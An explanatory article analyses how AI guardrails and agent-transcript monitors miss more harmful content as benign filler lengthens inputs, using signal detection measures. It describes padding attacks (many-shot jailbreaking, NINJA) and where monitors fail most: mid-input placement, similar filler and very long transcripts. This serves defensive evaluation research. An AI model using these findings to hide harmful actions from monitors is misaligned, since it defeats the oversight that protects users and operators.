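# How Harmful-Content Detection Degrades as Irrelevant Material Is Added to Inputs

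## Safety detectors, visual search and the measures both use

Harmful-content detection is the automated screening of text for material that the operator of an AI system does not want the system to receive, produce or act on. Another AI model usually does the screening, taking in text and returning a verdict. Such detectors do well on short inputs and worse on long ones. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) surrounded intact harmful passages with harmless encyclopedia text. The share of these passages that fifteen detectors caught fell by about 50 percentage points on average as inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words.

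Psychologists study a similar problem in visual search, where people look for one object in a display. People take longer or make more mistakes as more objects are added. Over decades of experiments, psychologists have developed exact measures of performance and have long debated what the decline means. Both the measures and the debate are useful for thinking about text, but they need to be adapted.

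### What detectors read

A guardrail is a model trained to label prompts or responses safe or unsafe. Chen and colleagues write it as a function that assigns one of those two labels to a text *x*, which is either a user's prompt or the prompt joined to the model's response. Developers often make a guardrail by training an existing language model further on labelled examples. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team trained Qwen3Guard this way on more than 1.19 million examples, covering harms from violence and self-harm to copyright violation. Qwen3Guard also has a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. Operators can count controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or let it through (loose mode).

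In the guardrail templates in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), the model receives a list of unsafe categories and a conversation, and has to judge only the last message, whether it comes from the user or the AI. The first line of its answer must read "safe" or "unsafe". RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching documents and adding them to a prompt so that a model can answer from them. A guardrail that checks such a prompt must also read the documents, and most of their content will have no bearing on harm.

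A monitor is a general language model prompted to judge whether a transcript contains harmful actions. The transcript usually comes from an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps by running commands, opening files and calling other software. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a 2026 post by an OpenAI researcher, describes a monitor that covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Including this reasoning makes the input longer, but OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring it as potentially "far more effective" than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

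*Classifier context rot* (2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, used a monitor prompt similar to one that Anthropic runs on its own transcripts. The prompt places the transcript between a list of behaviours to flag and some guidance on legitimate activity. The monitor must give a single true-or-false answer for the whole transcript, so one bad command among hundreds of ordinary ones should make the answer "true".

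### Why the inputs have grown

Developers measure length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model splits text into. An English word averages slightly more than one token. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, found that the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to more than 6,000 in late 2025. Most of the growth came from programming requests, which routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens. People were pasting in codebases, documents and old conversations and asking for something brief about them.

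Agents' inputs are much longer, because every step adds to the record. In the research sessions that *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) analysed, the median context was 9,764 tokens at an agent's first call to its model, 41,045 by the eleventh call and 68,118 by the thirtieth. Contexts reached these lengths despite frequent trimming. In about 91% of the sessions with more than one call, the context shrank at least once, typically to about a quarter of its previous size. A monitor with access to the full record also has to read the material that was trimmed from the agent's context.

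Full records can be enormous. *WebCoder* (2026) estimated the length of 1,556 sessions in which an AI agent built websites: the median was 364,000 tokens, the median number of turns was 153, and the longest session ran to just over two million tokens. For scale, *You don't need long context* (2026) counts a context as long from roughly 256,000 tokens upward, judging by the context windows of current frontier models. (A context window is the most text that a model can process in one go.)

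Some inputs are long because an attacker has padded them. Chen and colleagues give the examples of many-shot jailbreaking, where the attacker fills a prompt with demonstrations of harmful exchanges before making the real request, and the NINJA attack, where the attacker buries a harmful instruction in harmless text generated by a language model. Only the NINJA attack is a case of dilution, meaning that the harmful part's share of the input falls as benign text is added. The padding in many-shot jailbreaking is itself harmful, so a detector has more to find as the prompt grows.

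Chen and colleagues observe that developers have trained and evaluated guardrails almost entirely on short text. *Classifier context rot* reports that coding transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier benchmarks for monitors rarely went past 100,000. On one benchmark in that study, three leading models of early 2026 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of benign activity preceded them.

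### A visual search trial

In a visual search experiment, a person looks for a known target, such as a red vertical bar, among other coloured bars, called distractors. The target appears on only some trials. The person presses one key for "present" or another for "absent", and a computer records the answer and the response time. The number of items that could be the target is the set size, written *n*, which the experimenter varies from trial to trial.

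The search slope is the steepness of the line when response time is plotted against set size. If people take 600 milliseconds on average with 4 items and 760 milliseconds with 12, the 8 extra items add 160 milliseconds, so the slope is 20 milliseconds per item. Woodman (2026), in *Visual attention*, gives a typical range of 10 to 50 milliseconds per item when only a combination of features marks the target, such as a red vertical bar among bars that are red or vertical but not both. When one feature is enough to identify the target, such as a single yellow object among blue ones, the slope is close to zero.

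Woodman takes the slope, the added time per object, as evidence of a capacity limit in the mind, an interpretation that goes back to the feature integration theory of 1980. Verghese (2001) had already argued in *Visual Search and Attention* that this inference does not follow. Each item evokes an internal response that varies from one viewing to the next, so the response to a distractor is occasionally more target-like than the response to the target. Adding distractors makes this error more likely, even if the visual system processes each one as well as before.

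Verghese also preferred to measure accuracy, because a theory needs many fewer assumptions to predict accuracy than response time. In one common design, the observer sees two displays in succession and says which one contained the target.

Accuracy is a better measure than response time for text detectors. The computing time of a guardrail that returns only a label depends mainly on the number of tokens, not their content, so a slope in milliseconds would mostly measure the hardware. Text also has no obvious set size (*n*), unlike a screen showing twelve bars. A transcript of 300,000 tokens might contain 150 items if the candidates for harm are the agent's actions, or many thousands if any sentence could be the harmful one. Experimenters who pad inputs usually control the number of words or tokens, so *n* has to be inferred.

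### Hits, false alarms, sensitivity and threshold

A hit is a harmful input that the detector flags, a miss is a harmful input that it lets pass, and a false alarm is a harmless input that it flags. The hit rate *H* is the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Papers on guardrails tend to report *H* as "unsafe recall" and 1 − *F* as "safe recall". Neither *H* nor *F* depends on how common harm is in the traffic, because *H* is calculated only from harmful inputs and *F* only from harmless ones.

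The hit rate *H* alone is a poor measure of quality because a detector that flags everything has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory, the standard model of thresholds in human perception, addresses this by describing performance with two numbers. It assumes that every input produces some amount of evidence for harm inside the detector, and that this evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread for harmless and harmful inputs but a higher mean for harmful ones. The detector flags an input when the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

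Sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Verghese writes the same quantity for a target and a distractor as (μₜ − μ_d)/σ. Nobody has to observe the evidence directly to work it out, because the two rates are enough. Let z(*p*) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area below it, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. Then:

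*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*))/2

The formulas follow from the picture if the harmless mean is at 0, the harmful mean at *d′* and the threshold at *k*, all in standard deviations. *F* is the share of harmless inputs above *k*, so z(*F*) = −*k*. *H* is the share of harmful inputs above *k*, so z(*H*) = *d′* − *k*. Therefore z(*H*) − z(*F*) = *d′*. The second formula gives *c* = *k* − *d′*/2, the signed distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the means. The detector therefore flags few inputs of either kind when *c* is positive and many when it is negative.

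For example, Chen and colleagues tested one version of Qwen3Guard in both of its modes on the same 256-word inputs, and their recall figures convert as follows.

| Mode | *H* | *F* | z(*H*) | z(*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.879 | 0.153 | 1.17 | −1.03 | 2.2 | −0.07 |
| Loose | 0.565 | 0.036 | 0.16 | −1.80 | 2.0 | 0.82 |

The two guardrails are the same model, with the same labels for the same texts, and differ only in the threshold the operator sets. Hit rates alone would make the loose one look far worse at recognising harm. The measures mostly reflect the difference in threshold, as *c* changes by almost 0.9 and *d′* by about 0.2. The change in *d′* probably means that the two bell curves differ slightly in spread, so small differences in *d′* deserve some caution.

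The calculation also needs a measured value of *F*, which is not always available. *Classifier context rot* adjusted its prompts until each monitor raised false alarms on fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but did not measure the rate precisely. Its results clearly show that misses increase, but the exact *d′* is unknown.

### Two meanings of "attention"

Most language models are transformers, networks that hold a list of numbers for each token and update the lists layer by layer. Within a layer, components called attention heads carry information between tokens. For a given token, a head scores every token it can draw on and converts the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. A token with score *s*ⱼ gets the weight exp(*s*ⱼ)/Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ). The head then averages the information at all those tokens, using these weights, and passes the result on.

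Psychologists use the word "attention" differently. Woodman defines visual attention as the selection of some inputs over others for awareness, memory and action. In recordings from macaque monkeys, when two objects fall within the region of space to which a neuron responds, its firing rate is roughly the average of its rates for each object alone. Once the monkey is searching for one of the two, the neuron fires almost as if the other were absent. An attention weight, by contrast, is a quantity that a researcher can read from a running model. A model has many heads, each with its own set of weights, so a low weight on a harmful sentence in one head does not mean that the model failed to detect the sentence. Limits on human attention also give no direct reason to expect limits in a transformer.

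### What could have changed in the detector

When a detector's hit rate falls as distractors are added, at least four changes in the detector could explain it, and more than one may have occurred. The right repair depends on which changes occurred. An operator can reset a threshold, but doing so will not recover evidence that the detector never extracted.

Detection may degrade because of noise from the added passages. Each one is another chance for something harmless to look harmful, so the strongest response in the input, which decides the verdict under the max rule, becomes a less reliable sign of a target. The threshold may also have risen, so that the detector needs more evidence to flag a long input than a short one, and hits and false alarms both become rarer. The evidence may be diluted if the verdict depends on something like an average over the whole text, since the harmful part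 contributes less as its share shrinks. Or the detector may have a capacity limit and process each passage less well when there are more to process at once.

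## What changes when benign text is added: length, share, position and similarity

Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what changed in the input, and adding benign text changes several things at once. The input gets longer, and the harmful part makes up a smaller share of it. The harmful part may end up at the start, middle or end, and the filler (the benign text around it) may resemble it closely or not at all.

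The harmful share of an input is *s* = *h*/*L*, where *h* is the number of harmful words and *L* is the total number of words. A 100-word harmful passage makes up 39% of a 256-word input and 0.3% of a 32,768-word input. Adding filler around a fixed passage raises *L* and lowers *s* together, so either change could cause any extra misses. Keeping *s* fixed as *L* grows requires more harmful text, which may itself make detection easier. No experiment can change just one of the three quantities, so it helps to compare experiments that hold different ones fixed.

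### One harmful passage in a growing text

To build SafetyNIAH ("Safety Needle-in-a-Haystack"), Chen and colleagues took short texts, already labelled harmful or harmless, from 17 existing guardrail benchmarks. The texts were either user prompts or prompts with a response, and their average length per benchmark ranged from under ten words to a few hundred. For filler, they sampled 500,000 articles from English Wikipedia, joined neighbouring sentences into chunks of up to 2,048 characters, and threw out every chunk that any of several guardrails labelled unsafe.

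They then placed each labelled text in filler at one of eight total lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words, and at one of five positions: the start, the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Each text appeared once with random filler and once with filler on a related topic. This produced 30,400 inputs, with 2,200 harmful and 1,600 harmless at each length. The filler is harmless, so the correct label for each input is the label of the short text inside it.

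The tests covered thirteen openly available guardrails with between 4 and 20 billion parameters, the newest from early 2026. Two of them, both versions of Qwen3Guard, ran in strict and loose mode, for a total of fifteen configurations. The hit rate fell by an average of 50.1 points, but the drop varied widely among them. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Guardrail | Hits, 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | False alarms, 256 → 32,768 | Unreadable outputs, 32,768 |
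|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 16.3 → 43.1 | 39.7 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 7.9 → 1.8 | 0.0 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 | 7.9 → 15.0 | 7.5 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 | 32.8 → 22.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 | 18.9 → 20.1 | 6.5 |

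WildGuard went from catching most harmful inputs to catching 2 of 2,200. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, the largest model in the test, lost only 15 points. PolyGuard did almost as well up to 4,096 words, but it had the highest false-alarm rate at 256 words, so some of its correct detections come from flagging many inputs whether or not they are harmful. Chen and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic. That is true of the average, but NemotronGuardV2 did worse at 4,096 words than at 32,768.

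The last column matters because some guardrails stopped answering in the required format on long inputs. The researchers counted each unreadable answer as the wrong verdict, making it a miss on a harmful input and a false alarm on a harmless one. WildGuard's false-alarm rate of 43% at the longest length is probably mostly unreadable answers. These don't explain its misses, because its hit rate would still be below 1% if they were excluded. An operator could block or re-run an input that produces an unreadable answer, so it would be more useful to count these failures separately.

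They also distort the average for harmless inputs. The paper's text gives the mean change in safe recall as −1.3 points, but the fifteen rows in its table average +1.3. Safe recall fell for the four guardrails that often gave unreadable outputs and rose for all eleven other configurations, by 7.9 points on average. In those eleven, longer inputs led to fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which is what a higher threshold would produce. Only a calculation of *d′* can show whether sensitivity fell too.

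The filtering removed every chunk that at least one of the filtering guardrails flagged as harmful, so the filler is blander than ordinary text. A real document of 32,768 words would probably set off more false alarms than these inputs did.

### Filling the input with copies

To separate dilution from length, Chen and colleagues built a second set of inputs by repeating each harmful text until it reached the target length, which kept the harmful share at 100%. The average hit rate on these inputs fell from 85.4% at 256 words to 67.5% at 32,768, a loss of 17.9 points. With benign filler, it fell from 76.0% to 25.1%, a loss of 50.9 points. (These averages leave out Qwen3Guard's two loose modes, which is why the 50.9-point loss differs slightly from 50.1.) The researchers conclude that dilution is the main cause of the decline and that length accounts for the rest, through effects such as context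 window limits.

That would be a fair reading if the copies did nothing except hold the share constant. But they also multiply the targets. A 100-word passage fits into 256 words two or three times and into 32,768 words more than 300 times. Suppose that a detector notices each copy with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of noticing at least one of *m* copies is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

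If a detector has an independent chance *p* = 0.5 of catching each copy of a harmful passage, it has a 75% chance of catching at least one of two copies. If a longer input cut *p* to 0.01 but contained 300 copies, that chance would be 95%. The overall hit rate would rise even though the detector would be fifty times less likely to catch any given copy.

Real copies are far from independent. Because they are identical, a detector that misjudges one will tend to misjudge the rest, so 300 copies must help much less than the formula implies. Still, extra copies of a harmful text should help detection if they have any effect, and the hit rate fell by 17.9 points despite them. The loss due to length could therefore be more than 17.9 points, and the loss due to dilution less than the remaining 33.

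Repetition might also reduce detection, since a text repeated 300 times is unlike the inputs guardrails normally process. In that case, the 17.9 points would overstate the loss from length. The figure combines the loss from length with any loss from the unusual input, minus any gain from the extra copies, and the experiment cannot separate the three. The experiment also did not test harmless text repeated to the same lengths, so if guardrails tend to flag repetitive text of any kind, some of the detections have nothing to do with harmful content.

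Researchers could partly address this by keeping the length at, say, 8,192 words and inserting one, two, four or eight copies of the harmful passage among benign filler. This would measure how much extra copies help detection, which they could then account for when interpreting the original control.

Chen and colleagues' other evidence for dilution is that the hit rate falls as harmful text makes up less of the input. It drops from 73.7% to 31.7% for prompts and from 83.5% to 33.6% for responses as the harmful share goes from at least half to less than 0.5%. However, the smallest shares come mostly from the longest inputs, so this trend also largely tracks input length.

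Another result in the same paper makes length look more important. Six guardrails were tested on many-shot jailbreaking prompts, which are padded with harmful rather than benign text. Their average hit rate fell from 93.3% at around 4,000 words to 39.4% for the longest prompts, at about 58,000 words. One of the six, YuFeng-XGuard, gave unreadable answers to 88% of these prompts, but a single guardrail can account for at most 17 of the 54 points lost, so the other five must account for most of the drop. These prompts are much longer than SafetyNIAH's maximum, so the two losses are not directly comparable.

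The control with copies shows that benign filler degrades detection much more than an equal amount of repeated harmful text. This provides some support for dilution, but it does not measure the size of the length effect.

### Adding text with no content

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length using filler with almost no content. They gave models ordinary arithmetic, general knowledge and coding problems, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of blank space between the information needed and the question. At the greatest length, two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, lost between 7 and 48 points of accuracy, depending on the task. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points when the information was right next to the question and the blank space came before both. Three larger commercial models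 from 2024 and early 2025 generally lost less.

The models could usually still retrieve the information. With 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text added, Llama could copy out 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems in full without an error, but its accuracy on them had dropped by 24.2%. If guardrails behave similarly, one could be able to quote a harmful passage and still misclassify the input.

In their strictest test, Du and colleagues masked the filler, which means that they blocked the model from drawing on those tokens but still counted them when numbering positions. Accuracy fell by at least 7.9 points at 30,000 masked tokens. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, gives reason to doubt that length alone caused this drop. Liu hid one sentence in a long text, for example one stating that the secret code of the river is 4821, and asked for the code. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small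 model, masking 32,000 tokens of random numbers lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same numbers visible did not lower it at all. Masking creates a long gap in the positions, which did not occur in the model's training, and this gap seems to cause the drop.

Whitespace is also a poor neutral filler. On multiple-choice questions, Liu found that 4,096 tokens of whitespace lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, whereas ordinary neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. The losses Du and colleagues reported may therefore partly reflect how unusual the input was, just as the repeated passages in SafetyNIAH may have been unusual input for a guardrail.

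In Liu's retrieval task, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed at 96% or above with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text. Encyclopedia text is also neutral, but adding it made guardrails miss half of the harmful inputs. One difference is that Liu's question repeats the wording of the hidden sentence almost exactly, while a guardrail gets a list of categories such as "violence", and a harmful passage may share no words with that list. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models from mid-2025 and earlier, found that accuracy fell faster with length when the question and the relevant sentence were less alike. This weaker similarity could explain part of the gap between retrieval and harm detection, as could guardrails' training on short texts, but no single experiment here compares the two tasks on the same models.

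### Changing the share at a fixed length

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave a model a numbered list of sentences and asked it to return the numbers of the harmful ones. The sentences came from three collections of social media posts and Wikipedia comments, labelled for hate speech, offensive language and toxicity. They averaged about 30 tokens each, so a 6,000-token list held roughly 200 sentences. This is one of the few text experiments with an explicit set size, because every numbered sentence is a candidate.

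The main tests used lists of 600, 1,500, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens in which 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the content was harmful, with 128 random lists for each setting. The models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, all general models from 2024 with no extra guardrail training. Recall (the share of harmful sentences that the model listed) rose with the harmful share at a given length, and fell as the lists got longer. The pattern continued at 15,000 and 30,000 tokens for Qwen and Mistral, whose context windows were large enough.

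The scoring makes this a better test of length than the repeated passages in SafetyNIAH. If a tenth of the sentences are harmful, a list of 20 contains 2 and a list of 200 contains 20. If the model gave a single verdict for the whole input, 20 targets would give it more chances to be right. Here it gets credit for each sentence separately, so finding one does not make up for missing another. But longer lists also require longer answers, and some of the lost recall could come from writing out a long list of numbers.

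In a separate experiment, Ghorbanpour and Fraser fixed the number of harmful sentences, between 10 and 100, and added harmless ones up to a total of 200. Recall and precision both fell. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that really are harmful, and it needs careful reading because it depends on how common harm is. With hit rate *H*, false-alarm rate *F* and harmful share π,

precision = *H*π / (*H*π + *F*(1 − π))

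A detector with *H* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1 has a precision of 89% when half of the sentences are harmful but 30% when one in twenty is, even though it treats each sentence the same way in both cases. Precision can therefore fall as benign text is added even if the detector gets no worse. A fall in recall is evidence that the detector has got worse, because recall does not automatically change with π. The study's finding that overall performance peaked at a harmful share of around 25% has the same problem, because it is based on macro-F1, which is calculated partly from precision.

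The models also flagged fewer sentences when they read them together. Reading one sentence at a time, Llama-3 flagged 37% of the toxicity collection, although only 11% was toxic, and caught 98% of the toxic sentences. In lists, it flagged close to the true proportion, but its recall was lower. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps a model estimate how many sentences are harmful but not identify which ones. Some of the lost recall may therefore reflect a change in the threshold for flagging, as it may for the eleven SafetyNIAH configurations whose false alarms became rarer.

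### Frontier models reading agent transcripts

The detectors discussed so far are small. *Classifier context rot* tested larger models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on two kinds of transcript. For the first, the researchers inserted an obviously harmful action, such as sending the user's data to an outside address, into a clean coding session. For the second, they took transcripts from the benchmark MonitorBench, in which an agent does something more subtly dangerous, and padded them with clean sessions. The clean sessions came from one author's own work, so the filler consisted of the same sort of commands and file edits as the harmful action.

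The 2- to 30-fold increase in misses after 800,000 tokens of benign activity doesn't show what share of dangerous actions the monitors missed. A thirtyfold increase could take a monitor from missing 0.1% of them to missing 3%, or from 3% to 90%. In another test from the study, with 500,000 tokens of padding before a MonitorBench transcript and 100,000 after it, a monitor that answered without first reasoning caught only 5% of the dangerous actions. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also did worse with the padding, but its decline was much smaller.

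In long transcripts, all three models missed even some of the obvious dangerous actions. A larger reasoning budget usually raised the hit rate, but it did not help GPT-5.4 when all the padding came before the dangerous action.

These tests kept the amount of harm the same in the short and long versions, so, like SafetyNIAH's main test, they do not separate the effect of length from that of share. They do show that the decline is not limited to small guardrails or to inputs that exceed a model's context window. Although 800,000 tokens is around twenty times SafetyNIAH's longest input, this does not establish that frontier models can handle much longer inputs than the guardrails before detection declines. The two studies used different harmful actions, filler and instructions, and no guardrail in one was tested as a monitor in the other. Models released since early 2026 may do better.

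### Where the harmful part sits

Adding benign text usually also changes the position of the harmful content. Padding in front pushes it towards the end of the input, and padding on both sides leaves it in the middle. Guardrail developers have begun to include position in their testing. *AprielGuard* (2025), which introduces a guardrail of that name, describes a benchmark of long inputs with harmful content placed at varied depths in benign text.

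In SafetyNIAH, harmful texts were easier to detect at either end of the input than at the three positions in between. For prompts, the gap between the average for the two ends and the average for the inner positions grew from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 at 16,384 words. For responses, it grew from 0.1 to 17.9 points. Small gaps are expected at 256 words because the position can hardly vary in such a short input.

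A harmful prompt was easy to detect at both the start and the end of the input, but a harmful response was easiest to detect at the start, at every length, and no easier at the end than in the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that guardrails check both ends of a user's message for instructions and classify a response mainly by its opening. When the length doubled to 32,768 words, the hit rate for harmful prompts at the end fell from 55.5% to 31.3%, and they were no longer easier to detect there than in the middle.

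The effect of position varied across guardrails as much as the effect of length did. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, NemotronReasoning-4B scored 44 points higher when the harmful text was at the start or end of the input than when it was in between, while PolyGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard were fairly steady. WildGuard and ShieldGemma caught almost no harmful text at any position, so position could make little difference.

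SafetyNIAH's averages depend on which positions it tests. Two of its five positions are the very start and the very end, but these are a tiny fraction of the places a harmful passage could appear in a text of 32,768 words. If harm is equally likely to appear anywhere, the average gives too much weight to these easier positions, and the true hit rate is lower. If harmful requests mostly come at the end of a prompt, where people often put their question, the average may understate the hit rate at moderate lengths.

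*Classifier context rot* placed the same obvious action at different points in a long transcript. Monitors, too, missed it most often in the middle, especially when they answered without reasoning. In the 800,000-token test, the dangerous activity came at the end of the transcript, where it should have been easier to catch, so a position in the middle cannot explain the extra misses in that test.

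Position had different effects in other tasks. Ghorbanpour and Fraser put the harmful sentences together in one third of a 1,500-token list, and models generally did best when that was the first third and worst when it was the last. Mistral did slightly better on the middle third in two of the three collections. The overall pattern might arise because the models had to list sentence numbers in ascending order, so an answer that broke off early would lose the last sentences first. Chroma found no notable effect of position when it tested eleven positions in a simple retrieval task.

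### How closely the filler resembles the target

Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with three other kinds of filler: real conversations between people and chatbots, source code, and Chinese Wikipedia. For each, they tested six guardrails on the same 800 labelled texts, with the same lengths and positions. The table gives the average hit rate in percent.

| Filler | 256 words | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 32,768 |
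|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 68.7 | 59.3 | 44.0 | 30.3 | 27.3 |
| Code | 83.7 | 77.0 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 49.0 |
| Chinese | 71.7 | 63.7 | 51.0 | 44.3 | 38.7 |

Each figure rests on only about 50 harmful inputs per guardrail, so differences of a few points mean little. The difference between code and conversation filler is much larger, between 15 and 27 points at every length. Length, share and position were the same for both, so the type of filler must explain the difference. A harmful request in plain English probably stands out more among lines of code than among other people's requests to a chatbot. Code filler might also make guardrails more likely to flag inputs in general, but a combined score that penalises false alarms was highest with code as well, so this is less likely to be the full explanation.

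Guardrails caught slightly more harmful text when the Wikipedia filler was on a related topic than when it was random, by 1.7 to 4.5 points depending on the length. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard was the only exception. Chen and colleagues call this priming, meaning that filler about a risky subject keeps the model sensitive to risk. But an article about poisons or explosives may simply make an "unsafe" verdict more likely, whether or not the input contains anything harmful. The comparison covers only hit rates. False-alarm rates for harmless texts in filler on equally risky topics would show which explanation is right.

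In ordinary retrieval, adding similar material clearly lowers accuracy. Chroma asked models for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and added sentences about advice from a professor, or about the worst advice from the classmate. One added sentence lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Liu got a much larger effect by filling the text with statements in the same form as the hidden one. At 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21%. Most of the drop came from statements that gave a different code for the same item. Statements about other items did little harm in the shorter texts where Liu could test them separately.

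These results do not apply directly to a detector that gives one verdict for the whole input. A model that mistakes the professor's advice for the classmate's gives a wrong answer, but a guardrail that mistakes a harmless passage for a harmful one returns "unsafe", which is correct if the input contains real harm elsewhere and otherwise a false alarm. Harmless passages that resemble harmful ones can therefore raise the hit rate while making the detector less useful, and a study that counts only hits would show an improvement.

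SafetyNIAH's filtering removed most such lookalikes, but they are common in real inputs. A security engineer's transcript may contain many commands that would be alarming in another setting, and a medical discussion may describe overdoses in detail. If a monitor keeps flagging this material, its operator is likely to raise the threshold, and the monitor will then miss more real harm.

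## Sensitivity and threshold: two ways to miss more

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, LlamaGuard3-8B caught 66.1% of harmful inputs at 256 words and 14.5% at 32,768. The guardrail may have become worse at telling harmful text from harmless text, less likely to flag any text, or both. If its false-alarm rate had stayed at 7.9%, the whole decline would have been a loss of sensitivity, with *d′* falling from 1.83 to 0.36. If the rate had dropped to 0.2%, *d′* would have stayed the same and a stricter threshold would explain the whole decline. The actual rate was 1.8%, which suggests a mixture.

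### The calculation for two guardrails

Here is the full calculation for LlamaGuard3 and for Qwen3Guard-Gen in strict mode.

| Guardrail | Words | *H* | *F* | z(*H*) | z(*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 256 | 0.661 | 0.079 | 0.42 | −1.41 | 1.83 | 0.50 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 32,768 | 0.145 | 0.018 | −1.06 | −2.11 | 1.05 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 256 | 0.879 | 0.153 | 1.17 | −1.03 | 2.19 | −0.07 |
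| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 32,768 | 0.335 | 0.048 | −0.43 | −1.67 | 1.24 | 1.05 |

On these figures, both guardrails lost sensitivity and needed stronger evidence to flag an input. Not all of the rise in *c* comes from the threshold, because *c* is measured from the midpoint between the bell curves, which moves when the curves draw closer together. LlamaGuard3's threshold rose by about 0.7 standard deviations relative to the average harmless input, and the moving midpoint accounts for the other 0.4 of the increase in *c*.

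The same formulas can be used to estimate roughly how much detection an operator could recover by lowering the threshold. With *d′* at 1.05, lowering LlamaGuard3's threshold until false alarms return to 7.9% would raise the share of harmful inputs it catches from 14.5% to 36%, still far below the original 66%. For Qwen3Guard-Gen, returning to 15.3% false alarms would raise the hit rate from 33% to 59%, compared with 88% on short inputs.

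Ten of the fifteen configurations have usable figures at both lengths. In all ten, *d′* fell by 0.7 to 1.1 and *c* rose by 0.8 to 1.4.

Four of the other five often gave unreadable answers at 32,768 words. These count as wrong verdicts, so they lower *d′* even if the guardrail can still recognise harm. WildGuard's *d′* of −2.9 mostly reflects this scoring rule. Taken literally, it would mean that WildGuard found far more evidence of harm in harmless inputs than in harmful ones. The published table gives only the overall share of unreadable answers, not how many came from harmful inputs, so *d′* can't be corrected for them. The fifth, ShieldGemma, flagged nothing at that length, so its *H* and *F* were both zero. Because z is infinite at zero, *d′* and *c* are undefined.

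A guardrail normally outputs whichever label it rates as more probable, so its cut-off stays fixed as the text gets longer, and an apparently stricter threshold reflects a change in the evidence. Bland filler could lower the evidence for harm in every input, harmful or not, for instance if the verdict depends on something like an average over the whole text. Hits and false alarms depend only on where the evidence lies relative to the cut-off, so they cannot be used to tell whether the evidence fell or the threshold rose. In either case, the remedy is to flag long inputs at a lower level of evidence.

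### When the bell curves differ in width

These calculations assume that the evidence has the same spread for harmless and harmful inputs. If the spreads differ, moving the threshold changes the calculated *d′* even though the detector discriminates as well as before. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, points out that researchers applying this theory to language models had not fitted the two spreads separately. Cacioli also ran an experiment with three models and 168,000 trials, and found that raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, both increased sensitivity and shifted the criterion.

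Qwen3Guard allows a rough check of the assumption, because its strict and loose modes provide two thresholds at each length. When a detector applies different thresholds to the same evidence, the points (z(*F*), z(*H*)) fall on a straight line. The line's slope is the harmless spread divided by the harmful spread, so equal spreads give a slope of 1. At both 256 and 32,768 words, the slope is about 1.3 for Qwen3Guard-Gen and about 2.1 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a version that can check text while a model is still writing it.

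A stricter threshold could account for nearly all of Stream's decline in hit rate from 85%. If Stream's discrimination had not changed, and it had only moved along its 256-word line to the false-alarm rates it had at 32,768 words, its hit rates would have been 20% in strict mode and 9% in loose mode. The observed rates were 18% and 8%. The equal-spread formulas obscure this by making the two versions look alike, with *d′* falling in strict mode by 0.95 for Gen and 1.05 for Stream.

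The same calculation for Gen in strict mode predicts a hit rate of 63%, but the observed rate was 33%, so Gen did lose sensitivity. A comparison that doesn't assume bell curves supports this. In strict mode at 32,768 words, Gen caught 33% of harmful inputs with a false alarm rate of 4.8%. In loose mode at 256 words, it caught 57% with a false alarm rate of 3.6%. Changing the threshold alone cannot both lower the hit rate and raise the false alarm rate.

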